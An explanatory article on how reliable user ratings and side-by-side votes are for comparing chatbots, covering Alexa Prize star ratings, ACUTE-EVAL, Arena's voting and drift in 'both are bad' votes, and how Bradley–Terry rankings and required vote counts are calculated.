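# Users as Judges of Chatbots: How Reliable Are User Ratings for Comparing Conversational AI Models?

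## What does it mean to let users judge a chatbot?

A chatbot, or conversational AI model, is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which developers train on large amounts of text. New versions come out often, and developers and their customers want to know which is better. A common way to find out is to ask users. A user gives a conversation four stars out of five, clicks a thumbs-down, or picks the better of two answers on a public voting site. Whoever runs the comparison combines many of these judgments into a score or a ranking.

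Letting users judge a chatbot means having the people who talked to it say how good it was. Most users are lay raters, people with no special training in the subject of the conversation or in rating answers. The practice predates today's chatbots. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) sorts evaluations of earlier systems by whether users or outside judges gave the ratings, and by whether a rating covered the whole dialogue or a single exchange. PARADISE, the best-known method for evaluating systems that carry out a task, dates from 1997 and has users fill in a questionnaire after the dialogue.

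### Why ask users at all

Many tests of language models come with an answer key. MMLU, for example, is a large set of multiple-choice, exam-style questions, so a program can mark every answer right or wrong. Most conversation has no answer key, because a request such as "write a travel post about a trip to Hawaii" has no single correct response.

An answer key can also miss what matters to a user. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave an MMLU question to LLaMA-13B, a base model without training in conversation, and to Vicuna-13B, a version they had trained further on conversations. They asked what happens to the money supply when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. Both models correctly answered that it increases, so a test with only this question would have shown little difference between them. When asked for three examples of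 how this affects the user's daily life, LLaMA-13B produced variations on its sentence about the money supply, while Vicuna-13B explained the effects on interest rates, prices and jobs.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) adds a practical reason for letting users judge, which is that they keep asking new questions. A fixed set of questions can leak into the data developers use to train their models, and a high score then means less.

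The user also knows what the question was for. Someone who asks for a letter to a landlord knows whether it should sound friendly or threatening, but an outsider reading the exchange has to guess. In *Beyond Turing* (2019), four of the paper's authors rated from 1 to 5 how satisfied the user would be with a reply, using 30 samples from each of four collections of dialogues. They found it hard to tell whether a reply was appropriate from the earlier dialogue alone, and much easier once they saw what the user said next. The sample is small and the raters had a stake in the result, but anyone who judges another person's conversation faces the same difficulty.

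### Who else could judge

The main alternatives to users as judges are third-party raters, experts and language models. A third-party rater, often paid, judges a conversation that someone else had. An expert usually does the same but has training in the subject. A language model receives the text of the conversation and grading instructions, and returns a verdict.

| Who judges | Who wrote the prompt | What the judge can see | What the judge often cannot see |
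|---|---|---|---|
| User | The judge | The answers, and their own purpose and circumstances | Whether the facts are right, if the subject is new to them |
| Third-party rater | A user or a researcher | The text of the exchange | What the asker wanted and already knew |
| Expert | Usually a user or a researcher | The text, including errors that a lay rater would miss | What the asker wanted and already knew |
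| Language model | A user or a researcher | The text, sometimes with a reference answer | The asker's purpose, and errors in problems it grades badly |

How much it matters that an outside judge doesn't know the user's purpose depends on the conversation. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* describes work from 2013 that compared users' ratings with those of outside judges. The outsiders' ratings could not predict a user's satisfaction exactly, but the two were related strongly enough that the survey accepts outsiders' ratings as a replacement for users' own. The purpose was probably easier to guess then, when many systems did one narrow job, than it is with a general assistant that people ask about anything.

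Language models are attractive as judges because they are cheap and fast. Zheng and colleagues had them choose between two answers, score a single answer, and grade with a reference solution. On ten math problems, each tested with the two answers in both orders, OpenAI's GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials without the solution and 3 of 20 with it. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was shown misled it. Models have become far better at mathematics since those tests in 2023. Evaluation with a model judge still depends on people, because researchers usually validate the judge by checking how often its verdicts match human ones.

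### Stars, votes and traces of use

Users judge chatbots in three main ways. One is an absolute rating, such as one to five stars, which scores a single answer or conversation on its own. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, each held six conversations with six different chatbots. They chose the topics themselves and rated the chatbot after each conversation. These workers fall somewhere between users and hired annotators. They judged their own conversations, as users do, but the instructions had to ask them to talk to the chatbot as if they really wanted to, which ordinary users don't need to be told.

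In a side-by-side vote, a user chooses between two answers to the same prompt, usually without seeing the models' names until after voting. The user doesn't have to decide how good an answer must be to earn four stars, which two raters may judge differently. Chiang and colleagues chose this form for their site because they saw no easy way to get a large crowd of strangers to use the same grading scale.

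In-product feedback comes from people who are using a finished assistant for their own purposes. Some of it is deliberate, such as a thumbs-up or a complaint. The rest is behaviour that a company can record without asking the user anything, such as rephrasing a request, giving up, or coming back the next day. *Beyond Turing* found that a user's next message helps to show whether the last reply was good, which is one reason to take this behaviour seriously.

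### One vote on Arena

The best-known collection of side-by-side votes is Arena, a free public website that ranks models by its visitors' choices. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, describes how voting works. Visitors write their own prompts, such as a line of code to repair, a request for a poem or a question about tax. Two models answer, and the site shows both answers without naming the models.

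Chiang and colleagues describe the four buttons the visitor then has: one for each answer, one for "tie" and one for "both are bad". A vote for one of the answers is called decisive. A visitor who cannot choose yet may keep talking to the same two models and vote later, though few seem to do so. In the votes the site had gathered by January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes were based on a single exchange.

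Once the visitor votes, the site reveals both names and draws new models for the next prompt. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes that people cast while the names are hidden count towards the rankings. This excludes votes from the Side by Side mode, in which visitors pick two named models to compare. An answer may still contain the model's name or its maker's, so Chiang and colleagues used keywords to filter out such conversations. Arena uses the remaining votes to calculate a Bradley–Terry score for each model, fitted so that the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one beats the other.

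Arena began as a student research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and started collecting votes in April 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. It was later renamed LMArena, became a company in 2025, and announced its present name in January 2026. The company now also sells evaluations to AI developers. In January 2024, Arena had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. In *$100M in eight months*, dated June 29, 2026, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported totals of more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with over 10 million visitors a month. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, although some of those conversations took place in a mode without voting.

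Arena's platform-wide total includes votes from its leaderboards for images, video, web search, website building and other tasks. Its text leaderboard, the one most relevant to conversation, was based on 9,241,799 votes and covered 427 models on November 22, 2026 (Arena, 2026). Each vote involves two models, so the average is about 43,000 comparisons per model.

### What many votes can and cannot settle

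A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what people think it measures. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

User votes can be distorted by random noise or systematic bias. Random noise arises when visitors read carelessly, click the wrong button or have no real preference, so the errors sometimes favor one chatbot and sometimes the other. Systematic bias repeatedly pushes votes in the same direction.

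If 60% of the voters on a site prefer model A to model B, one random vote is weak evidence, since it favours B four times in ten. With ten votes, B leads about one time in six and ties about one time in five. With a hundred votes, B leads less than one time in fifty. With a thousand, A can expect 600 votes, and the standard deviation, the typical size of the chance variation, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 15 votes. B would win only if A fell short by more than 100 votes, and the odds against that are more than a billion to one. The calculation assumes that the votes are independent and come from the same population of voters, so it would not apply if one enthusiast cast all thousand votes, which would show only that person's preference.

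Suppose 60% of voters choose A, but only 45% would if both models' answers were equally long, because A writes longer answers and these voters tend to prefer longer ones. A thousand votes will usually place A's share within three percentage points of 60%, and a million within a tenth of a point. The result is correct about which model these voters prefer as the answers stand, but wrong about which has the better content. More votes from the same people would make the estimate more precise without correcting for length.

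A bias can put the wrong model ahead when it favours one of the models. A good design can neutralise some other biases, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues found an extreme case of this among language models used as judges. When given two very similar answers, an early version of Anthropic's Claude favoured the first in 75% of cases, whichever answer that was. One remedy they propose is to assign the positions at random. Over many comparisons, each model then benefits equally from coming first, so the bias makes the gap between the models harder to see but doesn't favour either. Random positions don't correct for a preference for longer answers, because a model that writes long answers does so in both positions.

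A verdict on one pair of answers is an item-level judgment, while the order of models after averaging over many pairs is a ranking-level result. The two can differ greatly in reliability. In the example, the 60% could arise because every voter wavers on every prompt, because A is plainly better at 60% of the tasks and B at the rest, or because the voters have two firm and opposite tastes. The average is the same in each case, but a second person judging the same two answers would agree with the first far more often in some cases than in others.

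Researchers cannot use Arena's ordinary votes to tell these possibilities apart, because each prompt normally gets only one vote, from the person who wrote it. Prompts also almost never recur across different pairs of models, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a public collection of 128,287 Arena comparisons. To learn how much people agree about a pair of answers, researchers have to show that pair to several people.

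Establishing whether votes are a valid measure requires evidence from outside the votes. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) describes crowd preference as a de facto standard for comparing models. Researchers validate automatic measures against human judgments, and voting sites use human judgments directly, but the paper points out that the field has hardly examined whether the conversations people judge to be good also lead to good results. Votes come close to directly measuring which chatbot a site's visitors like, but to learn which one gives sound tax advice, someone has to check the advice.

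## Are side-by-side choices more dependable than star ratings?

The Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition, was one of the largest early experiments in letting users judge chatbots. In 2017, sixteen university teams built chatbots for small talk about topics such as films, sport and politics. When the owner of an Alexa device asked to chat, Amazon connected them to a randomly chosen chatbot without naming the team behind it. At the end, Alexa asked them to rate from one to five stars how they felt "about speaking with this socialbot again". Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018) report more than a million conversations and hundreds of thousands of ratings in *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*.

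*Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon, 2018) reports that users rated fewer than half of the conversations and left the rest without giving a score. If users who enjoyed a conversation were more likely to stay and rate it, the average ratings were too high, and a chatbot may even have raised its average by driving its unhappiest users away before they gave a rating.

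The stars users gave were a poor guide to the quality of single conversations. In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, Liang, Zou and Yu (2020) studied 3,608 conversations about films with Gunrock, the chatbot that won the 2018 competition. (A Likert scale is a numbered scale, such as one to five.) Users gave five stars to 44% of the conversations, four to 18%, three to 16%, two to 11% and one to 11%. An expert then rated 50 randomly chosen five-star conversations and gave 27 of them four stars or fewer.

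They also had two researchers with experience of conversational systems compare about 400 pairs of conversations and judge which one would leave a user more likely to come back. In roughly a third of the pairs, these experts preferred the conversation with fewer stars. They disagreed with the ratings in 45% of pairs one star apart, which is close to chance, 38% of pairs two stars apart, 22% of pairs three stars apart and 15.7% of pairs four stars apart.

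The experts are not a perfect standard either. As outsiders, they may have missed a joke that the user enjoyed. The test was also hard, because every conversation was with the same chatbot, on the same subject and ten turns long, so the conversations differed less than those from two different chatbots would. Liang and colleagues concede that with a large number of ratings, a statistical test can show which of two systems is better even if the ratings are noisy. They object that the stars don't show which conversations went badly, which a developer needs to know to fix a chatbot.

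### Noisy stars, steadier averages

Amazon's figures for 2017 support the concession. The ratings averaged 3 stars, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If users had given each score from one to five stars equally often, the standard deviation would have been 1.4, so the real ratings were even more scattered. If each of two chatbots receives n ratings, chance typically shifts the gap between their averages by 1.5 × √(2/n) stars, which is about 0.21 stars with 100 ratings each and 0.02 with 10,000 each. During the competition, the average over all chatbots rose by 0.4 stars as the teams improved them. A difference of that size between two chatbots would have been barely detectable with 100 ratings each and easy to detect with 10,000.

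Different groups of raters also ranked the chatbots in much the same order. People who had talked to a chatbot at least twice gave 2.8 stars on average. Amazon recruited more than 2,000 users to judge how engaging their conversations were, and they gave only 2.4. Yet Venkatesh and colleagues found that each group's average ratings for the chatbots had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of users in general, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of the match with the repeat users is automatic, since their ratings also count towards the general average.

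Conversation length also shows how single ratings differ from averages. Shalyminov and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 between the length of a conversation with their chatbot, Alana, and its star rating. Across the competing chatbots, Venkatesh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between typical length and average rating. The comparison is loose because the first figure covers one chatbot and the second covers many, but users' moods and tastes would produce such a gap if they add noise to single ratings and largely cancel out in the averages.

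### Why people's stars differ

People use star scales differently. Suppose Ann gives everything one star more than Ben does. If Ann rates chatbot A and Ben rates chatbot B, a one-star lead for A comes entirely from Ann's generosity. If Ann compares A with B herself, her generosity applies to both and cancels out. With enough users, random assignment also balances generous and harsh raters across chatbots, but with fewer users their differences add noise. People also differ in what they reward. Venkatesh and colleagues describe one user giving a chatbot five stars because it was funny, while another might find the same chatbot ignorant.

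Ratings also cluster at the top of the scale. Given the distribution that Liang and colleagues report, two random conversations have the same number of stars 28% of the time, and most of those ties are at five stars. A user who has given five stars to a good conversation can't rate a better one higher. In five small studies where each user rated three chatbots, Amazon found that users who gave several of them the same score still had a clear order of preference among them.

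A single score for a whole conversation also depends on what the user remembers of it. Psychologists have found that people who judge a series of things give extra weight to the beginning and the end. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) found signs of this extra weight for the end of chatbot conversations, but not for the beginning. Their paid workers marked each reply during a conversation and then gave the whole conversation one to five stars. The marks for later replies predicted the stars better than the marks for earlier ones.

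Ratings can also change from one day to the next. Smith and colleagues found that their workers' scores depended heavily on the day of collection, perhaps because different people were working, so the researchers had to test all their chatbots at the same time. The first chatbot a person rates can also set the standard for the rest. For both reasons, scores of 4.1 in one study and 3.9 in another don't show which chatbot is better.

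### Comparing whole conversations

Asking people to choose removes some of these problems, but early side-by-side tests had another weakness. They showed a judge two replies to a single message, so they could not reveal whether a chatbot repeated itself later in the conversation. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, therefore put two complete conversations side by side. Paid third-party raters read both, ignored the human speakers, and answered a question about the chatbots, such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" The method became popular, and *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which presented the BlenderBot chatbots, used it as its main evaluation.

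Li and colleagues chose their questions by testing 13 wordings on about 20 people each. Everyone saw the same two conversations, one with a human speaker and one with a weak chatbot. When people had to call one speaker interesting and the other boring, 86.7% agreed on which was interesting. When they were asked only which speaker was more boring, 69.6% agreed. The gap amounts to three or four people, so the test gives reason to pay attention to wording but doesn't measure how much it matters.

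Their evidence that choices separate chatbots better than ratings do is mixed. They compared four chatbots that discussed subjects from Wikipedia and a human speaker, which made ten possible pairings. Choices about which was more engaging showed a statistically significant difference (one unlikely to be due to chance) in eight pairings, while ratings from an earlier study had shown one in six. For general small talk, ratings separated five of nine pairings, while choices between conversations with people separated three.

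Side-by-side choices separated all nine when the raters read self-chats, in which a chatbot talks to a copy of itself. Self-chats take less human effort because nobody has to talk to the chatbots, but they can mislead. One chatbot ranked fourth of seven in conversations with people but last in self-chats, because its self-chats quickly broke down in a way users would never have seen.

### No method wins everywhere

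Roller and Weston, two of ACUTE-EVAL's three creators, later worked with Smith and colleagues to test five evaluation methods on the same chatbots. In one method, a worker talked to a single chatbot and marked each reply. In another, the worker gave the chatbot a star rating at the end of the conversation instead. In a third, the worker chose between two chatbots' replies at every turn, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. The other two were versions of ACUTE-EVAL, one using conversations with humans and the other using self-chats.

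The researchers compared BlenderBot3B, which they expected to be the best model, with three related models. One was the same model without a minimum answer length, another was about thirty times smaller, and the third had been trained on Reddit posts but not further trained on dialogues. The table shows how often BlenderBot3B won when workers were asked which chatbot they preferred. For the methods in which workers rated one chatbot at a time, the researchers randomly drew a score for BlenderBot3B and one for the other model, and counted how often BlenderBot3B's was higher.

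| Method | Against shorter answers | Against a smaller model | Against no dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking each reply of one chatbot | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Stars at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |
| Choosing between two replies at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choosing between two conversations | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choosing between two self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |

Choosing reply by reply worked best when one of the models had no dialogue training and its answers often didn't fit the conversation. Smith and colleagues suspect that such answers are more obvious to the person who just asked the question than to someone reading a transcript. Choosing between whole conversations worked best when one model gave shorter answers. When one model was smaller, star ratings at the end of the conversation did slightly better than any kind of choice, and choosing reply by reply could not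 tell the two models apart at all. The star ratings came from only about 68 conversations per model, so differences of a few points between methods mean little.

A high figure in this table also counts in a method's favor only if BlenderBot3B was really the better model. The models in the first column differ only in the length of their answers, which is easy to see side by side. If workers simply prefer longer answers, the methods that asked them to choose were only better at detecting that preference.

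Choices made at the start of a conversation can also be misleading. In the choices between replies, BlenderBot3B, the smaller model, won only 26% of the comparisons on the first turn, apparently because it greeted people with "Hi" or "Hello" less often. On most later turns, it won more than half. Arena's visitors usually start with a request rather than a greeting, so this quirk may not affect their votes. But most of those votes are based on one exchange, so a weakness that appears only in the fifth would go unnoticed.

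Choices between self-chats gave the most repeatable results. When Smith and colleagues split their data into 45-minute blocks of work, BlenderBot3B's win rate typically varied by 6 to 9 percentage points between blocks with that method, and by 14 to 16 points with star ratings at the end of a conversation. Part of the reason is that a worker can compare two finished conversations faster than hold a new one, so each block contained more judgments.

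Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, found that ratings revealed more differences between chatbots than side-by-side choices did. They collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots and had trained outside raters judge them on eight qualities, such as relevance and consistency. Comparing the six possible pairs of chatbots on each quality gave 48 possible differences per method. With similar numbers of conversations, side-by-side choices showed 6 significant differences, ratings of whole conversations showed 18, and ratings of single replies showed 26.

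Choices were at a disadvantage in this test. There were only 32 for each pair of chatbots, so a chatbot had to win at least 23 for the result to be significant. A choice also records only which conversation was better, while two ratings record by how much. Choices and ratings of whole conversations each showed one difference in overall quality. Rating a conversation took less than three minutes, while a comparison took more than four. Finch and colleagues conclude that rating the whole conversation may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality.

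ABC-Eval is a proposed method for finding out what is wrong with a chatbot. Trained raters mark specific strengths and faults in each reply, such as contradicting itself or ignoring what the user just said. These marks explained the students' own verdicts on quality better than outside ratings or comparisons did. The method takes about 15 minutes per conversation and requires training that ordinary users don't have.

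So side-by-side choices don't always distinguish two chatbots more easily than ratings do. The argument for choices is stronger when a comparison runs for months or years, because the judges may change over that time.

### The same models, judged more harshly

People often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Sometimes they are right, because a developer can change the model while keeping the chatbot's name. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested another explanation, that users have become harder to please. Arena suits this test because its ballot allows both comparisons (a vote for one answer) and absolute judgments ("both are bad"). Choosing the better response does not establish that either is good, as AI Engineer points out in its account of a 2026 conference talk on Arena's data.

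The researchers used a log of votes that the site's operators published in August 2024. They kept only votes between "frozen" models, which don't change. These were 33 dated versions, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0314, and 73 models whose developers had published their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The researchers excluded 23 names that could refer to a changing model. The remaining data had 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and mid-August 2024.

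A plain count of "both are bad" votes over time would mislead, because new and better models kept joining the site. The researchers therefore estimated a separate baseline for each pair:

chance of "both are bad" = baseline for this pair + β × months since May 2023

These baselines, called fixed effects, account for everything constant about the two models, including how good they are, so β depends only on how verdicts on the same pair change over time. The estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, compared with an average "both are bad" share of 17.1%. For 2024 alone, the estimate was 1.91 points a month.

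Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, so they show the rise in "both are bad" votes without a regression. "Both are bad" became more common in all fourteen, and its share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Most pairs were on the site for a much shorter time. Voters cast 92% of the votes in 2024, and half of the votes were on pairs that Arena had tested for about two months or less, so the trend combines many short, overlapping periods. Among the few pairs with at least six months of votes, the share rose more slowly, by 1.10 percentage points a month.

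### The choice between answers held steady

The researchers describe a vote in terms of how good each of the two answers seems to the voter and the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter chooses "both are bad" if even the better answer falls below that threshold. Raising the threshold increases rejections but doesn't change which answer is better. It could still alter the results of the decisive votes, because the comparisons that drop out may differ from those that remain, so Chen and colleagues checked whether it did.

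In 2024, the model with the higher Bradley–Terry score won 66.5% of the votes that picked a winner, and this share showed no trend (0.00 points a month). Allowing for chance, it could have moved by at most about 1.9 points in either direction over the seven and a half months, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The share of ties hardly changed, so the extra "both are bad" votes came from people who would earlier have picked a winner.

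The results were less stable in 2023. The stronger model's share fell in the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, when the site had few votes on a small set of models. The figure also pools all pairs, so opposite changes in different pairs could cancel out. Even so, the 2024 data are the best available reason to prefer side-by-side choices when votes accumulate over a long period, because a change in voters' standards that would have distorted star ratings barely affected the comparisons.

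### Who became harsher, and what else might explain it

To check whether "both are bad" votes rose because enthusiasts came first and sceptics later, the researchers used the log's anonymous voter codes to compare voters with themselves. Among the 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair of models again more than a month later, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though this figure is based on only 11,642 votes.

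People who joined later also arrived with higher standards. For the same pair of models, a person's first recorded vote was 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers for each month later that the person had joined. Later joiners may have got used to better AI elsewhere, but they may also differ from early ones in other ways. Voters did not become harsher right after seeing a strong model, so if better AI raises people's standards, it seems to do so slowly.

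Each code identifies a network address, not a person. Everyone in an office or household may share a code, and someone who votes from both home and work may have two. This makes the within-voter results a little less certain than they look, although the results for newcomers are in the same direction.

The other possible causes lie outside the voters. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis 28 times with different adjustments and subsets of votes. The rise ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month, and it was statistically significant in all but one case. These are some of the checks:

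| What might have changed | Check | Rise per month |
|---|---|---|
| People asked harder questions | Adjust for language, code, maths and seven signs of difficulty | 1.63 points |
| People asked harder questions | Use only easy English prompts with one exchange | 1.30 points |
| Developers ran the frozen models differently | Use only dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.41 points |
| Developers ran the frozen models differently | Use only models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 points |
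| Arena redesigned its voting page | Compare only votes cast between one change and the next | 1.03 points |
| Many new visitors came in the last week | Leave that week out | 1.56 points |

Harder questions remain the most serious alternative explanation for the rise, because the log contains only labels, not prompts or answers, and two prompts with the same labels can differ a lot in difficulty. The researchers calculated how large the unrecorded changes would have to be to cancel the trend. If the unrecorded features were related to time in the same proportion as the recorded ones, all features together would have to explain about 23% of the variation in votes. The recorded ones explain 2%. Harder questions are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but they could account for part of it.

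The study also has weaker evidence for why standards rose than for the fact that they did. Arena's models improved almost in a straight line over the period, so the data can't separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that grew month by month. The votes also can't show whether people demanded more of the answers or read them more closely and noticed more mistakes. One result is consistent with the idea that better models raised standards. By the Bradley–Terry scores, a typical model on the site in August 2024 had an expected score of 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet the share of all votes that were "both are bad" was 19.4% at the beginning and 20.6% at the end.

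These results come from people who chose to visit a site for comparing AI models, and the votes end in August 2024. Models have improved greatly since then, and these data can't show whether users' standards have kept pace or levelled off.

### Correcting ratings with frozen models

If voters become harsher towards all models at about the same rate, researchers can measure the change on some models and subtract it from the results for the others. Suppose rejections in votes on model A rise by ten points in six months. If they also rise by nine points in votes between other models that haven't changed either, only one point of the rise could be due to A.

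Chen and colleagues tried this on the 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes over four months or more. Before the correction, 17 of them showed a significant rise in "both are bad", so a company tracking each model separately would have wrongly concluded that those 17 had deteriorated. For each model, the researchers then estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include it and subtracted the result. This removed most of the drift, reducing the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, but three models still showed a significant rise and one a significant fall.

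Any service that collects absolute ratings, whether stars or thumbs-up, could do the same by keeping a few old models in use for comparison. Frozen models still receive new questions every month, so a stricter version would show people the same saved questions and answers each time. Chen and colleagues also recommend asking two separate questions after every comparison, which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. These would replace a ballot on which voters who reject both answers can't say which was less bad.

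They don't advise removing the drift from every report. If people now use chatbots for harder work and need better answers, their lower ratings of an old model accurately measure their present satisfaction. Developers need the corrected figure to tell whether their model has changed, but the raw one to tell whether customers are still happy with it.

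## How do votes become a ranking, and how many are needed?

The simplest way to rank chatbots is by the share of votes each one wins, but that share depends on the opponents. A chatbot that wins 70% of its votes against last year's models may be weaker than one that wins half of them against the current leaders. Arena's models face different opponents because models join and leave, and the site doesn't draw all pairs equally often. In the site's first year, Chiang and colleagues chose closely matched pairs more often, since those were the hardest to separate. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry method, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It estimates the strengths of all models together from the results of all pairs.

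### From strengths to win rates

The method gives each model a positive number for its strength. The chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

If A's strength is 3 and B's is 1, A wins three votes out of four, so its odds are three to one. Odds multiply across pairings. If A's odds against B are three to one and B's odds against C are two to one, A's odds against C are six to one, so A wins 86% of their votes. The method can therefore predict the result of a pairing that no voter has judged.

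Leaderboards show the logarithm of the strength, which turns multiplying odds into adding points. Arena borrowed its scale from the Elo ratings of chess players, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)), where the gap is A's score minus B's

This is a logistic curve, steep around a gap of zero and flat towards 0% and 100%. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes, 200 points 76%, and 400 points 91%. Only the gaps between scores matter, so a site can raise or lower all its scores together. For the votes analysed in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Arena had fixed Mixtral-8x7B at 1,114 points and placed the other models relative to it.

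Arena first used the Elo system, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game and so gives recent games more weight than old ones. This suits chess players, whose skill changes over time. A frozen language model doesn't change, so there is no reason to give its latest votes more weight. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley–Terry scores because they are better statistical estimates, but kept the Elo scale.

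### Fitting three models by hand

Suppose voters cast 100 decisive votes on each pair of three models. A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 60 to 40, and A beats C by 75 to 25. The first two results are each odds of 1.5 to one. Multiplying them gives A odds of 2.25 to one against C, or about 69 votes out of 100, but A won 75. No three scores match all the results exactly, so the fitted scores can only approximate them.

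The usual compromise is the set of scores with the highest likelihood, which is the probability that those scores would have produced the votes that people actually cast. With many votes this probability is tiny, so programs add up logarithms instead:

log-likelihood = sum, over all votes, of log(predicted chance of the answer that won)

Setting the slope of this sum to zero gives a simple rule. At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Here A has 135 wins, B has 100 and C has 65. The results are symmetrical, so A must be as far above B as B is above C, which leaves one unknown, A's odds against B. Calling these odds x, A's predicted wins have to satisfy:

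100 × x/(1 + x) + 100 × x²/(1 + x²) = 135

Setting x = 1.5 gives 129 wins, which is too few, and x = 1.7 gives 137, which is too many. At x = 1.64 the total is 135. Odds of 1.64 to one correspond to a gap of 86 points, so if B's score is 1,000, A's is 1,086 and C's is 914. These scores predict that A wins 62% of votes against B and 73% against C, each within two or three percentage points of the real result. A computer does the same calculation for hundreds of models.

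If A and C had met 1,000 times instead of 100, the compromise would have been closer to their result. A site would therefore change the scores by showing some pairs more often than others. To prevent this, Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's weight by the probability that the site would show that pair. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, confirms that the site still reweights votes.

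### What happens to ties

The basic formula does not account for ties. According to Huang and colleagues, Arena enters every decisive vote twice and every tie as one win and one loss for each model, so a tie is worth half a win to each.

Counting each tie as half a win brings the scores closer together. Suppose A wins 50 of 100 votes, B wins 30 and 20 are ties. A then has 60% and leads by 70 points. If the ties are dropped, A has 62.5% of the remaining votes and leads by 89 points. Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things, so a gap from a site that drops ties isn't comparable with one from a site that counts them.

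### How many votes separate two models

The number of votes needed depends mostly on how close the models are. When two models are nearly equal, a model's share of n decisive votes typically varies by chance by 0.5/√n. Researchers usually call a lead significant at 95% confidence if it is at least 1.96 times as large as this, which would happen by accident in only 5% of comparisons between equal models. They also want enough votes to detect a real lead most of the time. To detect it in 80% of studies (80% power), the true lead must be larger by another 0.84 times the chance variation. Writing d for the true lead over 50%, this gives d = 2.8 × 0.5/√n, or:

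decisive votes needed = 1.96 / d²

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses the same formula with 90% power instead of the table's 80%, which raises the 1.96 to 2.63. The table's last column allows for votes without a winner, because Chen and colleagues found that 18.7% of Arena's votes in 2023 and 2024 were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad".

| Gap in points | Share of decisive votes the better model wins | Decisive votes needed | All votes needed |
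|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 | 160 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 | 600 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 | 3,700 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 | 15,000 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 38,000 | 59,000 |

Halving the rating gap between two chatbots quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. A small team can easily collect enough votes to find out whether its chatbot is 100 points better than another, but almost no one without a public site can collect enough to detect a 5-point difference.

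The table measures gaps on decisive votes alone. If the scores count ties as half wins, a 20-point gap in the scores means a larger gap on decisive votes. When 36% of votes have no winner, the better model must win about 54.5% of the decisive ones to lead by 20 points overall. Detecting that lead takes about 1,500 votes, including those with no winner.

Too few votes can make different models look equal. With 200 decisive votes, a study would miss a real 20-point gap nearly nine times in ten. Lee looked at 34 pairs of Arena models, each pair with at least 200 decisive votes. In six pairs, the better model won no more than 60% of those votes, and a typical one of these six needed about 500 votes for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Lee concludes that when a comparison has too few votes to detect a difference, researchers should say so rather than treat the result as evidence that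 the models are equally good.

Lee also suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate how many the full study needs. In one example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, and the formula gives 731 votes for the full study. But with 50 votes, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the true win rate could be anything from 42% to 70%. A pilot can show that one model is far ahead, but not whether the gap is 10 points or 50. It is safer to decide in advance what gap would matter and collect enough votes to detect it.

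### How shared opponents help

Ranking 20 models means comparing 190 pairs, and collecting 2,400 decisive votes on each would take 456,000 votes. But if A and B have both been compared with C, the rule that odds multiply along a chain makes those votes evidence about A against B as well. Using this indirect evidence, the Bradley–Terry fit needs only 240 votes per pair, or 45,600 in all, to reach the same precision if all 20 models are close in strength and every pair gets the same number of votes.

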